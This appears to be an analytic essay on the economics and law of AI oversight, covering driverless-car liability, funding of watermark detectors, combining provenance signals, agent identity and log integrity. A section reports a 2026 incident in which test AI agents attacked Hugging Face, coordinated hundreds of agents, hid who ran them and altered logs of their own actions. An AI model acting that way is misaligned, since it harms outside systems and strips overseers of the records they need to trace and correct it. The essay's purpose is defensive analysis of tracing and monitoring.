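A lamp could also change how much care the law expects of a pedestrian. In *Automatorts*, Talley (2019) asks whether people should owe more care around driverless cars. In his model, designers prepare a car for some situations and not others. In the situations it can handle, the car avoids the accident by itself, and any care the pedestrian takes is wasted. In the others, it behaves almost at random, so preventing an accident is entirely up to her, and she usually has to take more care than she would near a human driver.

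Suppose the car can't handle an encounter with a pedestrian, and her best response costs her $2 in waiting and detours. She still faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $3,000 injury, an expected loss of $3, so the encounter costs her $5 on average. The maker should extend the car's abilities as long as covering one more encounter costs less than $5. But a maker that risks only ordinary damages counts only the $3 and may stop too early. Talley would correct this by raising the damages a careless maker owes, in this example from $3,000 to $5,000, so that they also reflect the cost of people's caution.

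The pedestrian can follow this advice only if she knows which situation she is in. A lamp would show her that the car drives itself but not whether it can handle a child running after a ball. A court that expected more care from her because she had seen the lamp would be treating a vague warning as a useful one and making her bear part of the cost of the car's limits. Some people who see that a car is driverless may also take less care and step out in front of it because they expect it to stop.

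Suppose a town has 100,000 people who walk or cycle and 1,000 driverless cars. A beacon costs $5 a year per person, and sensors that detect people equally well cost $1,000 a year per car. Beacons would cost $500,000 a year in total and sensors $1,000,000, so beacons are cheaper only if they replace the sensors. But some people will forget their beacons, and visitors and small children may not have one. If the cars still need sensors to avoid those people, the town pays for both, a total of $1,500,000 a year.

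Even if beacons never failed, making them compulsory would be unfair. Pedestrians could already cross the road without a device. The car company brings the new risk to the street, earns money from it and can better afford to reduce it. Only the company can see how its cars perform over thousands of streets. Segal warns that the least-cost test tends to pick the visible human at the scene. Here, that could be a pedestrian without a beacon.

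The company may also have chosen to fit fewer sensors. Talley notes that when one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, it had one laser sensor, whereas earlier test cars had seven. The case shows how a duty to carry beacons could let a company save money on its cars and leave pedestrians to make up for the weaker detection, though it doesn't prove that more sensors would have saved the pedestrian.

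In the British survey, 44% agreed that other road users should not have to carry radio tags and 25% disagreed. About a quarter of answers to the questions on tags were neutral. Because the statement grouped pedestrians with human drivers, Tennant and colleagues think it may hide stronger feelings about pedestrians. However, more people supported than opposed replacing zebra crossings with traffic lights to help driverless cars, which would also require pedestrians to adapt, but not to carry anything.

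Supporters of beacons could point out that British cyclists already have to use lights after dark. Between the wars, cycling groups opposed compulsory rear lights because they thought drivers should be responsible for not hitting what was ahead of them. Few people would defend that position now. But a rear light helps every driver see the cyclist, and the cyclist can check whether it works by looking at it. A beacon would help only vehicles with the right receiver, and it could let companies track the person carrying it.

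The car companies could pay for the beacons. In the example, this would cost them $500 a car, but they would save $1,000 a car if they could then leave out the sensors. This would remove the financial unfairness, but people would still have to charge the beacons, carry them and give up some privacy. It would be better to offer free beacons to those who want them, such as cyclists on dark country roads, and to forbid courts and insurers from blaming anyone for not having one.

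### Paying for someone else's precaution

A free public detector lets people check AI content without paying for each check. A 2003 law similarly requires American credit bureaus to give consumers a free credit report every year so that they can find mistakes. The main drawback is that the company paying for such a service has reason to neglect it or turn it into advertising. In 2005, a company owned by the credit bureau Experian paid $950,000 to settle charges that it had advertised free reports without properly disclosing that it would enroll customers in a paid service. An AI provider might likewise hide its detector or not publish its error rates. A regulator could test the detectors, but that would also need funding.

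Subsidised certificates would help volunteers and small camera makers sign files. The nonprofit service Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates for encrypted websites since 2015, funded by sponsors including Mozilla and Google. This is cheap because software checks that an applicant controls a website. Proving that a camera protects its signing key takes much more work. A subsidy limited to the certificate would therefore leave most of the cost uncovered, while a cheaper test would make the signature less trustworthy. It would be more useful to pay for testing a few open-source signing tools that many projects could share.

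A levy on providers could fund either scheme. Weil describes an ideal version, a fee that rises with the risk people create and goes into a fund for victims, but he thinks it impractical for most accidents. Germany has charged the makers of recording equipment since 1965 to compensate authors and musicians for private copying. Such levies are crude, and in 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain could not apply its version indiscriminately to equipment that people clearly bought for purposes other than private copying. A charge on every AI image would likewise apply to sketches that never leave an architect's office. Charging more for unmarked output would be fairer, but such output is hard to trace to its maker. Customers would also pay part of any levy, 75% with the elasticities used above.

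Compensation for false accusations is the hardest to design. In a close precedent, American copyright law has since 1998 made people liable for damages if they knowingly make a false claim of infringement to get material taken down. The law exempts honest mistakes, which would include nearly all false accusations caused by detector errors. The alternative is to pay without proof of fault, as the United States does for vaccine injuries, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. That scheme presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appeared within a set time, and only people with other injuries have to prove the cause. No similar list could identify genuine pictures, so a photographer would have to prove that she took hers herself, which she may be unable to do.

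Who funds compensation for false accusations also affects how the platform runs its detector. In the earlier worked comparison, the detector wrongly flagged 8,000 human items. Compensating the victims at $1 per item would require 4 cents from every AI item, 40 times what marking it cost. If providers paid, the platform could keep using a careless detector. If the platform paid, it would have a reason to set a stricter threshold, but it might also switch the detector off. With compensation at $0.10 per false accusation, running the detector on unmarked items costs $2,520 in total and spares viewers $2,850 of harm, but the platform gains nothing from sparing them unless it also has to pay for the fakes it misses.

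Legislators often prefer to exempt small companies, an approach that needs no fund. But a threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in 2016 that firms cluster just under that size. Weil quotes an example of a factory that earns $1,000 at low output and $1,100 at high output. A taller chimney would cost $120 and prevent all its pollution. At low output the pollution does $110 of harm, less than the chimney would cost, so the factory doesn't have to build it and owes nothing. At high output the harm is $130, so the factory has to build the chimney and keeps only $980. It therefore stays small, although society would be $90 better off if it grew and built the chimney.

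Exempting small providers also leaves viewers with the harm, because a fake made with a small company's generator hurts them as much as one made with Google's. Small providers could instead still be required to mark their output, which free code makes fairly cheap, and use a shared detector instead of running their own. Their fee for the detector could start at zero and rise gradually with their output, so that no single extra customer would trigger a large bill.

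## How far oversight can rely on each kind of signal

Fees and subsidies can pay for signals, but they can't make people supply them honestly. The party that can supply a signal most cheaply is often the one that gains most from omitting it. Marking an AI video may cost a fraction of a cent, but a fraudster who expects to earn $500 from the video still won't mark it. This is a problem for overseers, such as a regulator enforcing a marking rule, an investigator tracing an incident, or an AI company's safety team monitoring its own agents.

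### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose AI made 200 of 1,000 items, and 70% of those 200 carry a mark. The other 60 are among 860 unmarked items, so an unmarked item has a 7% chance of being AI-made, compared with 20% for all items. If the makers are deceptive and mark only 10%, 180 of the 980 unmarked items are AI-made, or 18%, so an overseer can learn almost nothing from a missing mark.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before anyone looks for a mark, the odds that AI made an item are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how often a piece of evidence occurs with AI items divided by how often it occurs with human ones. Marks are missing from 30% of the AI items and all the human ones, so the ratio for a missing mark is 0.3. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.3 gives odds of 0.075, which is the same 7% chance as before. With deceptive makers the ratio is 0.9, and at a ratio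 of 1 a missing mark wouldn't change the odds at all.

Most collections contain work by both kinds of maker. Suppose 20 of the 200 AI items are deceptive and only two of those are marked, compared with 138 of the other 180. The overall marking rate is still 70%, but deceptive items make up 10% of all the AI items and 30% of the unmarked ones. An investigator looking for the unmarked deceptive items would still have to search 860 unmarked items. A regulator could truthfully report that 70% of AI content was marked and know very little about the content that does the most harm.

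Marks are more useful for measuring totals, as Susser and colleagues recommend. They note that a watermark detector needs less outside calibration than a wastewater test, because the same protocol controls both adding and detecting the mark. However, a regulator can't learn from the detector how many makers are marking. Suppose the regulator finds marks on 14% of items and assumes that 70% of AI-made items are marked. It will estimate that AI made 20% of all items, but if the marking rate had fallen to 50%, the true share would be 28%. Running an AI-content detector on a random sample of unmarked items would help the regulator notice the change, at far less cost than checking everything.

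A mark's presence is usually stronger evidence than its absence, especially when the mark goes against the interests of whoever supplied it, as when a creator labels her own work as AI-made. Someone who says his picture is a real photograph gains if people believe him, so he should have to prove it.

Marks on other people's work need more caution. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The new record accurately shows that AI changed part of the picture, but a checking tool that reads only the watermark may label the picture AI-made. Young and colleagues suggest that tools show the original picture and the edited area so that people can judge whether the edit matters.

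### When two signals are better than one

An overseer can combine independent evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unmarked AI items and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. For an unmarked item in the first example, a flag raises the odds that AI made it from 0.075 to 1.35, a 57% chance. A flag from a second, independent detector with the same accuracy rates would raise the odds to 24.3, a 96% chance.

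The detectors are independent only if one's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. Two detectors trained on the same examples may both misclassify the same plain style as AI writing. If the second always gives the same result as the first, its flag adds no information, and the chance that the text is AI-written stays at 57%. Suppose instead that the second flags 95% of the AI items that the first correctly flagged and half of the human items that the first wrongly flagged. The ratio of those rates is 1.9, which raises the chance to 72%. An investigator who multiplied the ratios as if the detectors were independent would be nearly certain of the case, even though more than a quarter of such accusations would be false.

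Marks from one source can also go missing together. Suppose signed records and watermarks are each missing from 30% of AI items. If they went missing independently, only 9% of AI items would lack both, and an item with neither would have about a 2% chance of being AI-made. But if both are missing because the maker used a generator that adds neither, the chance is still 7%, the same as if the overseer had checked for only one. A platform that strips the record, by contrast, usually leaves the watermark in place. An overseer therefore has to consider why a signal might be missing before counting its absence as separate evidence.

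Adding weak signals may not help much. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint (a short summary of how a file looks or sounds, which a company stores for later comparison). They assumed favourable conditions, in which the company makes and signs the file on its own secure servers and links all three signals in its databases. Only 20 combinations gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed and that its record was unchanged. In all 20, the file either carried a valid record that matched it or had a watermark that led to a matching stored record, so a watermark and a fingerprint were not enough without a matching record.

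Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies let forensic investigators see the weaker ones too. This makes sense because an investigator can follow up a fingerprint match and drop it if it leads nowhere, while a viewer may conclude from the match alone that the picture is fake. But fingerprinting is expensive at scale, and the company would be paying for databases that mostly help other people's investigations.

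### When the record and the watermark disagree

A file can pass both a record check and a watermark check even when the two results contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with 500 AI images. The researchers added a watermark developed by Meta and signed copies with two different records. The first record disclosed that AI had made the image. The second mentioned only an edit in a photo editor, but it was still valid because the C2PA standard doesn't require signers to disclose AI. A public tool for checking Content Credentials showed the same image as AI-generated with the first record and as human-edited with the second. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise who had issued the researchers' certificate.

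As of March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared the two signals. Their joint check reads both and sorts files into the states below.

| Signed record | AI watermark | What an overseer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Very little |
| None | Found | AI probably made or changed the file, but its history is unknown |
| Valid | None | The signer's account has nothing against it, but may still be false |
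| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The two signals agree |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Found | The record leaves out AI's part, by mistake or on purpose |

The joint check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The watermark was a pattern of 256 bits, and the detector required three quarters of them to match. About half matched in unmarked images, as expected by chance. At least 90% matched in every marked image, even after editing. These results depend on a strong watermark, and the tests didn't include signed photographs from real cameras.

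If a weaker watermark didn't survive editing, only the misleading record would remain, and the file would move to the third row of the table. Nemecek and colleagues consider this case arguably more dangerous than a contradiction, because the joint check can't detect it.

A contradiction is useful evidence because the signals usually come from different parties. The AI provider adds the watermark, and whoever edits the file signs the record, so a deceiver would have to control both signals to make them agree. But a contradiction doesn't prove fraud, since a designer might crop an AI image that a colleague sent her and export it from a program that doesn't check where the image came from.

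Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require programs to look for watermarks before signing. The maker of an editing program could build in this check once, and the designer could correct the record before publishing. People who want to deceive would use a program without the check, so platforms and newsrooms would still need to do their own comparison of the signals. This would take little extra work, but only for watermarks whose detectors they are allowed to use.

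### What an agent's ID has to be tied to

Investigators of an incident involving AI agents need to trace the agents' actions to someone who can answer for them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this link to a human owner or user "thin" identity. They use "thick" identity to mean identifying the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals.

In an example from Arbel and colleagues, a family lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the family's network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection between the two networks. Thin identity would show the FBI whom to question. Arbel and colleagues want thick identity so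 that the law can also penalise agents directly, for instance by taking away their resources. Thick identity could also help investigators by showing whether the same agent was behind other incidents.

According to Chan and colleagues, an ID can support thin identity only if someone authenticates a person or company and links that person or company to a particular agent or its actions. The ID should also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates, since the agent could split a harmful task into parts that look harmless separately. Existing identifiers do this poorly. Network addresses change, and several people may share one. A login token works for only one service, so it can't connect what an agent did at a shop with what it did at a bank.

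Many organisations can't tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work much like passwords for programs. If ten agents share a key, a log that records only the key can't show which of them acted. Otsuka and colleagues also found no deployed standard for tracing authority through a chain of agents that delegate to one another.

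An organisation can give each agent its own key fairly cheaply, and nobody else can do it. But the organisation has little reason to, because the keys might later help someone prove that it was responsible. As Arbel and colleagues put it, everyone who makes or uses agents risks liability, and so would prefer the agents to be hard to trace.

The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. Its contracts and other legal acts would be valid only if they carried the company's digital certificate, which could be traced to the owners. This should work well when the other party can insist on seeing the certificate before signing a contract or making a loan. But an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need to show a certificate, so an investigator would have to reason from the absence of one.

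### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents didn't identify who was running them, so the two companies had to work it out. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between July 11 and 13.

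Hugging Face did the first part of the work by reconstructing more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions before it disclosed the attack on July 16. Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) reports that it used its own AI systems for this, which took hours instead of days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, at the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it.

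OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records matched on a set of credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after OpenAI's internal investigation. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

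Identifying the source took about nine days from the start of the peak and about one day from OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face could infer from the attacker's behaviour that it was dealing with AI agents, but it needed records that only OpenAI had to determine whose they were. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Investigators also depended on OpenAI to work out which agents had done what. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the events of July 7 to 13, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Forlini reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and 700 that had joined the attack. A safety team can't rely on logs that the agents it is watching can change, and the two organisations also found that agents had worked to alter the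 logs of their own actions.

AI companies could speed up tracing by letting victims submit details of an attack, such as network addresses, credentials and times, and then searching company logs for matches. If OpenAI had done this when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it might have found the link several days earlier. Searching logs would cost much less than reconstructing an attack, but companies would need rules to protect other users' data. It wouldn't help if the attacker had run an open model on a private computer, because no AI company would have the logs.

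### Making declarations trustworthy

A regulator can test whether a provider marks its output by using the product like any other customer. If the regulator generates 300 images through ordinary accounts and all of them carry the mark, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar images lack it. The test is cheap, but the regulator needs a detector it trusts and has to stay anonymous, since a provider that recognised the accounts could take special care to mark their images.

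Some declarations, such as a company's statement of what its agents are allowed to do, need an expert audit instead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning. It certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. In 2009, Edelman found that TRUSTe-certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites may have had more reason to want a certificate.

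How auditors get their work and pay can matter as much as what the audit costs. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors normally worked for the factories they inspected. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors made far fewer false reports of compliance, and the factories they inspected polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their output.

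Liability for false marks puts the cost on the people who lie. As with disguised agents, the penalty has to rise as the chance of detection falls. If a false camera record earns a fraudster $100 and investigators catch 5% of such records, the penalty would have to be at least $2,000. If that penalty also applied to honest mistakes, a photo agency that got 1% of its records wrong would expect to pay 0.01 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $1, for every picture it signed, and might stop signing. The law could avoid this by penalising only people who knew their record was false or were careless about it.

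Liability for false statements also leaves a gap, because a record can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Someone who edits an AI image can truthfully record the edit and leave out where the image came from. To close that gap, the law would have to require signers to disclose AI's role when they know about it. Even then, victims and regulators would have to pay for investigations up front, and they would recover little from a fraudster who was anonymous or had no money.

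If an independent body held the detection keys, it could check files when the provider itself is under investigation, and the investigator wouldn't have to trust the provider's answer or show it the file. A thief could use stolen keys to forge marks, so the body would need strong security, perhaps with several organisations each holding part of a key. Providers could fund the body through fees.

An outside record of agents' logs would be much cheaper. Each day, an AI company could compute a hash of its logs and send it to an independent timestamping service. If an agent or employee later changed the logs, the hash would no longer match. The service would never see the logs themselves, so users would lose no privacy.

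| Safeguard | Main cost | Who pays first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tests of marking | Generating and checking a sample | Regulator | Marks that people or platforms remove later |
| Expert audits | Auditors' time | AI companies, ideally through a common fund | Changes after the audit |
| Liability for false marks | Investigations and court cases | Victims and regulators | Anonymous fraudsters, or those with no money |
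| Independent key holder | Security and staff | Providers, through fees | Content that never had a mark |
| Outside timestamps for logs | Very little | AI company | Entries missing or false from the start |

Anonymous tests are particularly good value when the provider is large. The regulator needs about 300 images whether the provider makes a million images a year or a billion, while the cost of investigating individual false marks rises with the number of cases.
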